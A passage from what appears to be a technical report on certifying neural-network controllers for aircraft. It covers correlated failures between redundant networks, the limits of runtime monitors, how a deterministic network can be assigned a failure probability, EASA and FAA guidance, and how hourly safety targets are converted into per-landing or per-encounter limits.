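The first term is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, if one input in a thousand is hard, and a version has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest, then each version fails on one input in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in 100 million, but the true figure is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. The same reasoning applies to separately trained networks if training a network is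 treated as equivalent to writing a program.

### How often do networks fail together?

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports the most direct experiment, which tested whether two image-classifying networks failed independently. They did not, even within eight groups of images sorted by how uncertain the networks were. Training the networks with an increasing penalty for failing together brought the correlation between their failures below 0.3, but also reduced average accuracy from more than 91 percent to about 72 percent. Statistical tests still did not confirm independence.

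The penalty may even have made the pair less safe. If two networks each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.28 and ρ close to 0.3, the two networks would be wrong together on about 14 percent of images. The original networks were each wrong on fewer than 9 percent of images on average, so they could not have been wrong together on more than 9 percent.

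If a correlation of 0.3 also held for two networks that each fail once in 100,000 inputs, they would fail together about three times in a million inputs, compared with once in ten billion if their failures were independent. But the researchers measured that correlation among networks with ordinary error rates, so it is weak evidence about very rare errors.

Larger comparisons exist for language models. These models are far removed from flight control, but the results bear on designs that detect errors by comparing two networks, because such designs miss an error when both networks give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, against 13 percent expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 71 models, the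 figure was 60 percent. When wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, which is discouraging for aviation because a manufacturer would want both networks to be accurate.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how many errors such a comparison would catch. It used probes, which are small classifiers that judge from a language model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate one's errors. Choosing models from different families reduced shared error by at most 1.8 percentage points. The 2025 study found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company, so the value of using different suppliers is uncertain, but neither result suggests that doing so makes errors close to independent.

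Cima and colleagues are more hopeful about using several networks to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because they think different models are likely to behave differently on them. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) gives some reason for doubt. It tested this approach on a simulated aircraft that taxied by camera, and the group of networks did not accurately predict which images would lead to a failure of the whole system. It also tested a detector trained to recognise images on which the network's estimate was badly wrong. The detector was too optimistic in some regions, because a large error in the estimate was a poor guide to whether the system would fail.

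### How much can a monitor be trusted?

Monitors for neural networks are still far from missing only one dangerous output in 10,000. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several on a vision-based landing system. When all of them ran together, they rejected about half of the inputs that caused errors. Their availability cost, a measure of the good images they also rejected, was about 0.3. The monitor for unfamiliar images was especially prone to rejecting good images, because it rejected foggy or noisy ones even when the network could handle them.

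A monitor that missed half of the dangerous commands would leave the rate in the worked example at 5 × 10^-6 per hour, 5,000 times the target. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these monitors judged individual images, and a landing can still succeed despite a few bad ones. False alarms also matter. The FAA asks manufacturers to assess a monitor's unwanted operation as well as its failure to act, and an aircraft that often hands control to its backup depends heavily on that backup.

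Cima and colleagues object to relying on monitors for more general reasons. Finding a safe state to recover to may be the hardest part of the task, and even a taxiing aircraft may not be safe if it stops on a runway. Switching between controllers can introduce new behaviour that is hard to analyse. A monitor that has to recognise other traffic needs perception about as good as that of the network it checks. In that case, they argue, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting the extra complexity into the network itself. They would give the network, its tracking software and its check for unfamiliar inputs a high level of development assurance, and would not lower that level because of a separate monitor. They leave open whether future work might justify some reduction.

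Their objection is strongest for tasks such as traffic detection, where there may be no simpler way to tell that the network is wrong, and weaker when the monitor can use different information from the network. In a taxiing system they describe, a camera-based network finds the runway centreline, and a monitor using satellite and inertial navigation can trigger a stop if the aircraft strays too far from it. Low sun can blind the camera without affecting the satellite signal, so a manufacturer would have a much better chance of showing that the network and the monitor fail independently.

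## Can a deterministic neural network be given a failure probability?

To include a neural network's mistakes in a fault tree, engineers need a probability for them, as they do for pump breakdowns. Two pumps of the same make fail at different times, so engineers can count the failures over many hours and calculate a rate. A network's mistakes are more like design errors. If it misreads an image today, every copy in the fleet will misread the same image in ten years. Aviation engineers do not normally assign probabilities to design errors.

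### How aviation treats software

For conventional software, regulators rely on development assurance instead of a failure probability. Safety engineers assign each program a level from A to E based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A means a failure could be catastrophic, level D means it would have minor effects at most, and level E means it would have no effect. The more severe the possible effect, the more thoroughly developers have to review, test and document their work.

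In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA says this practice assumes that only hardware fails at random. When engineers calculate the probability of a failure condition, they count only the chance that a flight computer's hardware breaks or that the computer receives bad inputs. Regulators accept that a rigorous process has made serious mistakes in the program unlikely enough, without believing that the program is perfect. Engineers treat any remaining mistakes as possible common causes of several failures.

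This arrangement works less well for neural networks, partly because the usual evidence of rigour is less informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of structural coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have exercised. In a conventional program, low coverage shows testers where there might be undetected mistakes. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage. Developers also can't trace each parameter back to a written requirement, because the parameters come from training data.

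The other problem is the network's known error rate. A programmer who finds a wrong output would normally correct the program before release, but a team that trains a network to 99.9 percent accuracy may release it with the remaining errors. Leaving those errors out of the safety calculation would be hard to justify.

### Where the randomness comes from

The case for a failure probability is that the network's inputs arrive at random. Nobody can predict exactly what a camera will record on the next thousand approaches, because that depends on the weather, the sun and other traffic. If the network is wrong on a fixed set of images, the probability of a wrong output is the probability of encountering an image from that set.

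Pai writes this as a sum over every possible input x:

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) × Pr_X(x)

Here y is the correct output for x, and Pr_X(x) is the probability that x occurs in service. The term 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Its values are fixed after training, so all the randomness comes from Pr_X. For example, if the network is wrong only on two kinds of image that make up 0.02 and 0.03 percent of what the camera records, its failure probability is 0.05 percent. For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

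Pai then proves that this probability equals the network's generalisation error, a standard quantity in machine learning. Generalisation error is the average loss over all the inputs a network might receive, where the loss is a score for how bad an output is. If every wrong output scores 1 and every right one scores 0, the average loss is the share of inputs on which the network is wrong, which is the sum above. Developers already estimate generalisation error when they test a network on data that were not used in training. The error rate in such a test therefore also estimates the failure probability, provided that the test data have the same distribution as the inputs in service.

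The proof covers networks that choose between two answers, such as "sign" and "no sign". A controller usually outputs a number, and developers often score it on its average error, which does not determine a failure probability. Suppose one network's estimate of the aircraft's heading is off by half a degree in every image, while another's is off by 50 degrees in one image out of a hundred and exactly right in the others. Both have a mean absolute error of half a degree. If an error of more than 5 degrees counts as a failure, the first network's failure probability is zero and the second's is 1 percent. Pai leaves numerical outputs to future work, but a tolerance like this would make every output either right or wrong, so the formula would apply.

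Software reliability researchers had made the same argument about ordinary programs long before. A program with a bug also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but its users see crashes at irregular intervals because the inputs that trigger the bug occur at irregular intervals. The researchers estimate the program's failure rate for a given operational profile, which lists the kinds of input it receives in use and how often each occurs. Pai cites Dong and colleagues, who drew on the same idea to define reliability metrics for neural networks.

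If this argument is right, determinism is not a good reason to leave software out of the calculation. A better reason is that nobody can run a program or a network long enough to measure a probability near 10^-9. Pai accepts that the recommended practice for fault trees covers only hardware failures, but replies that the arithmetic works for any probability and that he uses the tree to set a requirement for the network, not to prove that the network meets it.

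Hardware failures are not purely random either. An engineer who knew every flaw in a pump and every load on it could in principle predict when it would break. But flaws differ between pumps, which spreads failures across the fleet, whereas copies of a network share all their flaws, so their failures can be much more concentrated.

### When a low average hides certain failure

Suppose a landing network always misjudges the runway when the sun is low ahead and the surface is wet, and never makes a mistake otherwise. If one landing in 100,000 happens in these conditions, the failure probability is 10^-5 per landing. A fleet that makes a million landings a year would have about ten failures a year.

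An airline might make two evening flights a day to a rainy airport with a west-facing runway, where the dangerous conditions occur on one landing in 200. The failure probability on this route is 5 × 10^-3 per landing, 500 times the fleet average. With 730 landings a year, the route would account for between three and four of the fleet's ten failures. Failure is certain when the conditions occur, so if five aircraft with the same network landed there during one such sunset, all five would fail.

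A pump with an average failure probability of 10^-5 per landing would be much less dangerous to that airline. Its failures would be spread fairly evenly across the fleet, and a failure on one aircraft would not make a failure on the next more likely. The pump and the network have the same fleet average, so the average can't be used to tell them apart. The FAA's limits on hidden failures address a similar weakness of averages, but they don't obviously cover a working network that is always wrong in a certain kind of sunset.

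A manufacturer who knew about the problem could retrain the network or prohibit landings in those conditions. The greater danger is that nobody notices it. If developers tested the network on 20,000 landings chosen at random from airline service, there would be about a four in five chance that none had both low sun and a wet runway, in which case the network would get a perfect score.

EASA warns in Issue 2 that error estimates are averages. It suggests that developers look for inputs with unusually large errors, find out which parts of the operational domain they come from, and change the design or restrict its use. This could reveal the sunset problem only if the data included some wet sunsets.

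### When the inputs change

A failure probability depends on the distribution Pr_X as well as on the network. The same network has a failure probability of 10^-5 per landing across the fleet and 5 × 10^-3 on the route to the rainy airport, because Pr_X is different. A manufacturer therefore has to state which distribution its figure assumes. That distribution is an estimate, and for a new kind of aircraft there may be few flight records to base it on.

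If no input becomes more than k times as common as the developers assumed, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of k, because each term in the sum grows by no more than that. For example, if the network failed only on wet sunsets and they became twice as common, its failure probability would double. No such limit exists for inputs the developers thought could not occur. If an airport installed a new type of runway light that the network always misread, the failure probability there could go from almost zero to almost one.

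Pai recognises that the probability of a missed sign may change as the inputs drift. He recommends describing the operational domain carefully and, when choosing the period a probability covers, considering how long the domain's distribution is likely to stay stable. This is awkward for an aircraft target, because the FAA's average covers the whole life of the fleet, which may be several decades. An estimate valid for five years would cover only part of that period.

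EASA's answer is to keep checking after the aircraft enters service. In Issue 2, EASA asks manufacturers to record data that would reveal a shift in the inputs, set thresholds in advance, and check that the assumptions behind the design still hold. They could then update the original safety assessment with data from service. In September 2026, EASA also suggested that other aviation authorities ask applicants how they would detect and manage data drift. For very rare failures, manufacturers would have to monitor the inputs rather than wait for the accident rate to rise, because by then people would have died.

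A controller can also shift its input distribution, because its commands affect its later inputs. Suppose developers test the network on images from approaches flown by human pilots, who stay close to the correct path. If the network flies slightly too far left, its camera will show the runway from angles that are rare in those recordings. Its failure probability could then be much lower on the recorded images than in flight. Developers can reduce this problem by testing the network in a closed loop, where its commands affect the images it receives.

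### Outside the operational domain

A probability calculated for the operational domain applies only while the aircraft stays inside that domain. According to Cima and colleagues, checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development is an "essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data.

The overall probability also has to include inputs from outside the domain. Let p be the rate of failures inside it, q the rate at which the aircraft meets conditions outside it, and d the chance that the monitor fails to notice. If every unnoticed excursion leads to a failure, and the backup always succeeds when the monitor works:

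total failure rate = p + q × d

Suppose the target is 10^-9 per flight hour and failures inside the domain account for half of it, so p is 5 × 10^-10. If the aircraft leaves the domain once every million hours, q is 10^-6, and the monitor can miss at most one excursion in 2,000. If it missed half of them, the total would be about 5 × 10^-7 per hour, 500 times the target, even if the network never failed inside its domain.

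EASA expects such a monitor to be fairly simple to build for a network that receives a few numbers, such as airspeed and altitude, and much harder for one that receives images. An image can be unusual even when the visibility, time of day and airport are all within the domain's limits. Pai therefore wants the rest of the system to ensure that inputs fit the distribution used in development as well as those limits.

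Developers could also define the domain more broadly from the start. Machine learning researchers usually measure robustness, meaning how well a network copes with disturbed or abnormal inputs, separately from its ordinary accuracy. Pai would include abnormal inputs in the domain and divide the failure probability in two:

R_p = R_r + R_g

R_r is the part due to a lack of robustness, and R_g is the part due to mistakes on normal inputs that the network did not see in training. The total would then include failures caused by dirty lenses and strange reflections instead of excluding them by definition. But to calculate it, developers would need to know how often such abnormal inputs occur, and these are the inputs they have the least data on.

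### What EASA asks for

EASA wants both a rigorous process and a number. It calls the process learning assurance and extends it to the collection of data, the training of the network and its installation on the aircraft's computer. Where a safety assessment needs probabilities, Issue 2 also asks for metrics that give a conservative estimate of the probability of each way the network can fail. The suggested method has nine steps, which amount to the following:

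1. Define what the network should do, list the ways it can fail, and choose metrics that measure those failures.
2. Convert the metrics into failure probabilities, with a margin for worse performance on new data.
3. Work out how later processing, such as combining the results of several images, changes those probabilities.
4. Investigate the inputs with unusually large errors and deal with their causes.
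5. Write safety requirements based on the results.

The margin in step 2 comes from the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on the data used to develop it and its error on all the inputs it might receive. If a network is wrong on 0.1 percent of the development data and the gap is at most 0.2 percentage points, the safety assessment should assume an error rate of up to 0.3 percent. Mathematical bounds on the gap hold for almost all datasets. They also apply to the average over all inputs, so a network could satisfy them and still fail every time at sunset. EASA recognises that the margin might be too large to be useful, in which case developers would have to constrain the training further or change the system around the network.

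In a footnote, EASA calls relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "challenging" and says it needs further investigation. EASA also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The safety calculation must account for randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, while learning assurance covers gaps in the developers' knowledge, such as conditions missing from the training data. An undiscovered region of inputs where the network always fails is a gap in knowledge, so it might not affect the calculated probability at all, and protection against it would come from learning assurance.

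EASA's Issue 2 also initially excludes machine learning items at levels A and B, the levels for software that could cause catastrophic or hazardous conditions. The method for estimating failure probabilities therefore has no immediate use for a network that could crash an airliner by itself, the case where a target of 10^-9 would matter most.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, bases the work on Issue 2 and lists the initial airworthiness regulation among those to be amended. The table shows the progress that Ryan and EASA had reported by September 2026.

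| Document | Published | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, and the basis for the new rules |
| First proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA had yet to respond |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Comments closed on 12 August |
| Second set of proposed rules | Still to come | Will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation |

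EASA's first proposal, written in response to the European Union's AI Act, contains general standards for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. An aircraft that flies itself without a pilot falls under the newer concept paper, which EASA (2026) extended to operations where the human user is remote or absent. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the second set of rules was due in 2026. That set would probably contain any detailed requirements for aircraft certification.

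### The joint industry standard and the FAA

Manufacturers and regulators are also writing a technical standard through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE (group G-34) and EUROCAE (group WG-114). The committee concluded in an earlier report that traditional development assurance alone was not enough for machine learning. Pai contributed parts of his work on failure probabilities to the committee. The standard was still unpublished in July 2025, and EASA's September 2026 overview does not mention it, so its status in late 2026 is unclear.

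The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that an applicant describes its network in a white paper and then agrees with the agency on how to show that the network is safe. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with low-risk functions and with networks that do not keep learning in service.

Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, followed this route with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins submitted information about the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method of compliance. But the function is level D, which means its failure would have minor effects, and the FAA does not require a probability calculation for minor failure conditions. The agreement is a useful precedent for the kinds of evidence a developer might provide, but the FAA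 could approve it without deciding whether a network can have a failure probability.

In an FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) considered a much more dangerous application, a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings film the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and the autopilot steers. The researchers assumed the system was at level A, which EASA would not yet accept.

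Paul and colleagues built their safety case on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the existing software guidelines. A developer has to show that a product has three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the users actually need. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm. They support each property with a structured argument that connects evidence about the network, such as its accuracy and training data, to the dangers for the whole aircraft.

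The study found the approach promising but in need of further work, and it does not represent FAA policy. An argument of this kind could give good reasons to trust a network without an estimate of how often it will fail. But the Overarching Properties do not supply a failure probability, so a manufacturer that wanted to include the alignment network in a fault tree with a target of 10^-9 per hour would still have to estimate one and state the conditions under which the estimate holds.

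## How is an hourly target turned into a rate per episode?

To turn an hourly target into a limit per episode, engineers divide it by the number of episodes in an average flight hour. With T for the hourly target, r for the number of episodes per hour and p for the largest acceptable probability that one episode ends in failure:

p = T / r

For a function that responds to demands, r depends on how often the demands arise. If an aircraft meets conflicting traffic once every 1,000 flight hours, r is 0.001, and a target of 10^-9 per hour allows a failure probability of 10^-6 per encounter. For continuous control, such as holding attitude in cruise, r depends on where the tester cuts the flight. An hour contains 1/L episodes of L hours each, so the formula becomes:

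p = T × L

Shorter episodes have a smaller limit each, but the aircraft is no safer, because it flies more of them.

Sometimes a controller does several jobs, and a failure in any of them could lead to the same failure condition. The manufacturer then has to add up the contributions:

r_1 × p_1 + r_2 × p_2 + … ≤ T

It can divide T among the jobs as it likes, just as it can divide a target among components.

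### Adding small probabilities

These formulas treat the risk in an hour as the sum of the risks in its episodes. Strictly, if n episodes fail independently, each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 60 independent episodes each have a failure probability p of 1 percent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^60, or 45 percent, while adding the probabilities gives 60 percent. The difference is negligible at the probabilities that matter for aircraft. If p is 1.7 × 10^-11, the sum over 60 episodes is too high by less than one part in a billion.

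Adding the episodes' failure probabilities is also safe when the episodes are not independent. As with an OR gate, the sum can only overstate the total probability, because it counts any overlap more than once. According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, engineers often use this upper bound in fault trees, where the exact formula for 30 minimal cut sets has over a billion terms. If a patch of fog makes a controller fail for ten one-minute episodes in a row, the sum counts one accident ten times, which makes the limit per episode stricter than it needs to be.

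### The average flight

The FAA sets out four steps for calculating the fleet average in Appendix F of its 2024 circular:

1. Define the average flight. Its duration is the total hours the fleet will fly divided by the number of flights. Engineers also estimate how long it spends in each phase, and add taxi time where appropriate.
2. Calculate the probability of the failure condition on one such flight.
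3. Average that probability over all the flights in a relevant period, such as the life of the aircraft.
4. Divide the result by the duration of the average flight in hours.

In step 2, the failure rate can differ between phases. If λ_j is the failure rate in phase j and d_j is the length of that phase in hours, the probability for the flight is:

P = 1 − exp(−(λ_1 d_1 + λ_2 d_2 + …)), which is close to λ_1 d_1 + λ_2 d_2 + … when the risk is small

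Suppose a controller causes a catastrophe at a rate of 10^-10 per hour during 3.9 hours of climb, cruise and descent, and 2 × 10^-8 per hour during the last six minutes (0.1 hours). The probability of a catastrophe during the flight is 3.9 × 10^-10 + 2 × 10^-9, or about 2.4 × 10^-9. Dividing by four hours gives 6 × 10^-10 per flight hour. The controller meets a target of 10^-9 per flight hour, although its rate in the last six minutes is 20 times the target.

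Step 3 matters when the risk grows from one flight to the next. A fixed network is the same on every flight, but its monitor might break without anyone noticing. If the monitor breaks at a rate of 10^-6 per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is broken rises from zero just after one check to 10^-3 just before the next, with an average of 5 × 10^-4. If the controller issues dangerous commands once in a million hours, broken monitors would lead to catastrophe at an average rate of 5 × 10^-10 per flight hour.

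### Failures confined to one phase

The FAA does not allow this averaging for failure conditions that occur only in certain flight phases or operations. Engineers must instead calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the average flight is. A target of 10^-9 per flight hour then becomes 10^-9 per flight.

For a landing failure on flights that average four hours, r is 0.25, so averaging over the whole flight would allow a probability of 4 × 10^-9 per landing. But under the exception in the FAA's current guidance, the limit for a function used only for landing is 10^-9 per landing, the same as in a literal reading of the 1982 circular.

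Whether the exception applies depends on how the failure condition is defined. "Loss of pitch control" can happen at any time, so a manufacturer could average it over the flight even if most of the risk came at the end. "Loss of pitch control during landing" would fall under the exception. The exception is more lenient than averaging when the mean flight is shorter than an hour. On half-hour flights, averaging would allow only 5 × 10^-10 per landing.

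European guidance has no such exception. Under the section 25.1309 guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, engineers count only the "at risk" time when they calculate the probability for a flight, then divide by the average flight duration. The limit for the four-hour example is therefore 4 × 10^-9 per landing. The latest amendment listed in EASA's *CS-25 Large Aeroplanes* dates from December 2023. EASA's *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023) describes that amendment's changes to the guidance as concerning development assurance and references, so the averaging method probably stayed the same. A manufacturer that wants approval from both agencies has to meet the lower figure.

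MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* argues against an exception, based on the "Arsenal" draft of the circular. It describes the original aim as keeping the chance of a catastrophe from one system below 1 in 100 over ten million flight hours. For that purpose, only the total risk per flight matters, not when it occurs. The article compares a system with a constant hazard to one that is dangerous only in the first 30 minutes. The last column of the table adds the result under the FAA's exception.

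| Hazard | Mean flight | Probability per flight | Averaged, per flight hour | With the FAA's exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 per hour throughout | 10 hours | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | Does not apply |
| 10^-9 per hour throughout | 2 hours | 2 × 10^-9 | 10^-9 | Does not apply |
| 2 × 10^-8 per hour, first 30 minutes only | 10 hours | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | 10^-8 |
| 2 × 10^-8 per hour, first 30 minutes only | 2 hours | 10^-8 | 5 × 10^-9 | 10^-8 |

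On ten-hour flights, the two systems would cause equally many accidents, but the FAA would accept one and reject the other.

MathPages justifies the averaging in terms of deaths per passenger-mile. Large airliners cruise at similar speeds, so dividing the risk per flight by the flight's duration holds short-haul and long-haul aircraft to the same standard on that measure. MathPages also argues that an exception would contradict the guidance, which already has a method for failure rates that vary by phase of flight. That objection no longer holds in the United States, because the 2024 circular contains both the method and the exception.

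The passenger-mile argument still works if the goal is to limit deaths for a given amount of travel. But people also care about surviving a particular trip, and a long cruise doesn't make the landing that follows any safer. The FAA's circular says only that the risk should not be "averaged out". The exception is also practical for a landing controller because the limit stays the same if an airline moves the aircraft to shorter routes.

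### When a rare condition counts as rare

A manufacturer could make almost any controller look safe by arguing that it fails only in rare conditions. The FAA restricts this by telling engineers that they should usually assign a probability of 1 to any discrete condition for which the aircraft is designed, such as flight in cloud or landing in Category III weather, which has the lowest visibility. Suppose a controller crashes in one out of 100 million landings in thick fog, and one landing in 100 takes place in such fog. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10^-10 per landing, well within the limit. If the fog is assigned a probability of 1, the figure is 10^-8, ten times the limit.

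For some other conditions, the FAA lists probabilities that a manufacturer can use without further justification. EASA has a similar list with fewer figures.

| Condition | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary icing conditions | 1 | 1 |
| Crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing | 10^-2 or 3 × 10^-3 per flight | 10^-2 per flight |
| Gusts and turbulence at the design limit | 10^-5 per flight hour | 10^-5 per flight hour |
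| Abandoned landing (go-around) | 7 × 10^-4 per flight | No accepted figure |
| Rejected take-off at high speed | 7 × 10^-6 per flight | No accepted figure |
| Cargo compartment fire | 4 × 10^-8 per flight | No accepted figure |

If a list has no accepted figure, the manufacturer must justify any probability below 1. The manufacturer can also propose other conditions or values if statistically valid data or service experience supports them.

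Even accepted exposure figures can differ widely. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the FAA gives a probability of 10^-2 per flight based on in-service observation and 4 × 10^-6 based on a later study. If a neural network had to respond correctly to that condition and the limit was 10^-9 per flight, it could fail once in ten million demands using the first figure and once in 4,000 using the second, a difference of a factor of 2,500.

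Engineers may multiply the probability of a condition by the probability of a failure only if the two are independent, or if they account for the dependence. A neural controller is often more likely to fail in unusual conditions, so the right calculation uses its failure probability in those conditions:

P(condition and failure) = P(condition) × P(failure, given the condition)

If strong crosswinds occur on one landing in 100, a limit of 10^-9 per landing allows the controller to fail in one strong-crosswind landing in ten million. It would be wrong to compare that one-in-ten-million limit with the controller's failure rate over all landings, because most landings are in light winds.

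Pai's formula for a network's failure probability conflicts somewhat with the FAA's approach. Pai weights every input by how often it occurs, so failures in rare conditions add less to the total. The FAA would usually not reduce the probability for rarity if the aircraft is designed for the condition. On a strict reading, if an aircraft is designed to land on wet runways in low sun, that combination is treated as certain, and a network that always fails in it has a failure probability of 1. The FAA does not discuss how to apply the rule to neural networks. Applying it to every possible combination of weather and light would mean requiring 10^-9 in the worst conditions the aircraft might meet.

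A design must also meet the single-failure rule, even if the catastrophe would be rare. The FAA generally rejects a design in which one failure combined with an operational or environmental condition causes a catastrophe, but it does not require engineers to consider conditions that are extremely remote or outside the normal flight envelope.

A similar restriction applies to protective functions that are rarely needed. The FAA puts the rate of cargo fires at 3.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour. Dividing 10^-9 by that rate gives 0.03, so a fire protection system could fail in one fire out of 35 and still meet the hourly target. To prevent this, the FAA says any single failure that disables such a system should meet the criteria for a major failure condition, about 10^-5 per flight hour. A neural function that the aircraft almost never needed would require a similar minimum standard, because T / r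 alone would allow a high failure rate per episode.

### One controller in three uses

The table applies the formulas to a controller with a target of 10^-9 per flight hour on an aircraft whose flights average four hours. Each use is a separate failure condition with its own target.

| Use | Episode | Episodes per flight hour | Largest failure probability per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | One minute | 60 | 1.7 × 10^-11 |
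| Landing, FAA method | One landing | Judged per flight | 10^-9 |
| Landing, EASA method | One landing | 0.25 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Collision avoidance | One traffic encounter | 0.001 (assumed) | 10^-6 |

Under the FAA's method, a controller that failed once in 100 million episodes would fail 600 times too often for stabilisation and ten times too often for landing. For collision avoidance, its failure rate would be one-hundredth of the allowed maximum.

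The encounter rate in the table is an assumption, because the real rate depends on the airspace and on what counts as an encounter. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and French partners searched UK and French recordings from 2009 for events involving two known problems with TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. They found four in 3.4 million flight hours, a rate of about 1.2 per million hours for this narrow type of encounter.

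If a neural controller handled only events like these, a target of 10^-9 per hour would allow about one failure per 1,200 events. But four events is a very small sample. The true event rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 3 per million hours, which would put the limit between one failure in 300 events and one in 3,000. Routine traffic conflicts are far more common, so a controller that handled all of them would need a much stricter limit.

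An encounter is a short episode. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, the current system tells the pilot to climb or descend at most 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. It then reassesses the instruction every second. A neural replacement working at the same pace would make about 35 decisions per encounter, compared with 3,000 in a minute of stabilisation at 50 updates a second.

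### Standards that already use two units

#### Automatic landing

Regulators have judged automatic landing on a per-landing basis since the 1960s. An older issue of EASA's rules required automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) uses the probabilities that a landing breaks certain limits as its criteria.

| Event in one landing | Acceptable probability, all variables as expected | Acceptable probability, one variable at its worst |
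|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 metres past the runway threshold | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10^-6 (beyond 823 metres) | 10^-5 (beyond 914 metres) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline of a 45-metre runway | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Load above the structural limit | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10^-7 | 10^-6 |

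These figures are much higher than 10^-9 because most of the events are not crashes. An aircraft whose outer wheels are 21 metres from the centreline still has 1.5 metres of runway on that side. Scoring landings this way also lets engineers measure every landing instead of waiting for an accident. They can show compliance mostly by simulation, typically checked against about 100 real landings.

The last column limits how far a manufacturer can rely on bad conditions being rare, without treating every condition as certain. A landing system that almost always failed in one kind of wind might meet the average limit but not the worst-case limit. EASA's list of variables includes wind, landing weight and the ground guidance signal, but not sunlight. Conventional systems follow the guidance signal instead of a camera image. For a camera-based neural controller, EASA would have to add light and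 visibility to the list to catch the wet-sunset failure described earlier.

EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), which covers the lowest-visibility landings, has a separate requirement on the probability of losing the whole landing system below the "alert height". It covers only the last part of the approach, where the system has to keep working after a fault because the crew may be unable to see the runway.

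#### Satellite navigation

The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for satellite navigation limit the probability that the position signal is dangerously wrong without a timely warning. The limit is 10^-7 per hour in cruise and 2 × 10^-7 per approach for the more precise types of approach. The organisation did not convert one limit into the other by time alone. Multiplying the hourly limit by the duration of a three-minute approach would give 5 × 10^-9 per approach, which is forty times stricter than the actual limit.

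#### Collision avoidance

Engineers usually judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = (probability of collision with the system) / (probability of collision without it)

Both probabilities cover the same set of encounters. A ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine collisions out of ten, after subtracting any it causes. To turn the ratio into an hourly rate, engineers need to know how often aircraft would collide without the system. If there is one encounter every 1,000 hours and one in 10,000 would end in a collision, the rate without the system is 10^-7 per hour. Meeting a target of 10^-9 then requires a risk ratio of 0.01.

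With these numbers, the limit of 10^-6 per encounter in the three-use example applies to collisions, not to wrong manoeuvres. A controller that did nothing would collide in only one encounter out of 10,000. A tester who applied the same limit to every wrong manoeuvre would demand a far better controller than the hourly target requires.

Collision avoidance also uses hourly rates. EUROCONTROL calculated that the two known problems created a collision risk of 9.8 × 10^-9 per flight hour, or one collision every seven and a half years. That was about ten times the tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment.

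#### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels and sets a maximum failure rate for each in two units. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists these limits. The "low demand" limits are for equipment that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, and the "high demand" limits are for equipment in continuous operation.

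| Safety integrity level | High demand, failures per hour | Low demand, failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least strict) | 10^-5 | 10^-1 |
| 2 | 10^-6 | 10^-2 |
| 3 | 10^-7 | 10^-3 |
| 4 (strictest) | 10^-8 | 10^-4 |

At every level, the limit per use is 10,000 times the limit per hour. By the formula p = T / r, that corresponds to one use every 10,000 hours, or slightly more than a year, which fits the standard's low-demand boundary of one use a year. The low-demand limits would be unsafe for a function used more often. If an aircraft met traffic every 1,000 hours, a collision avoidance system that failed once in 10,000 uses would fail at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, ten times the hourly limit for level 4 and 100 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition.

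### What breaks the conversion

#### Flights of different lengths

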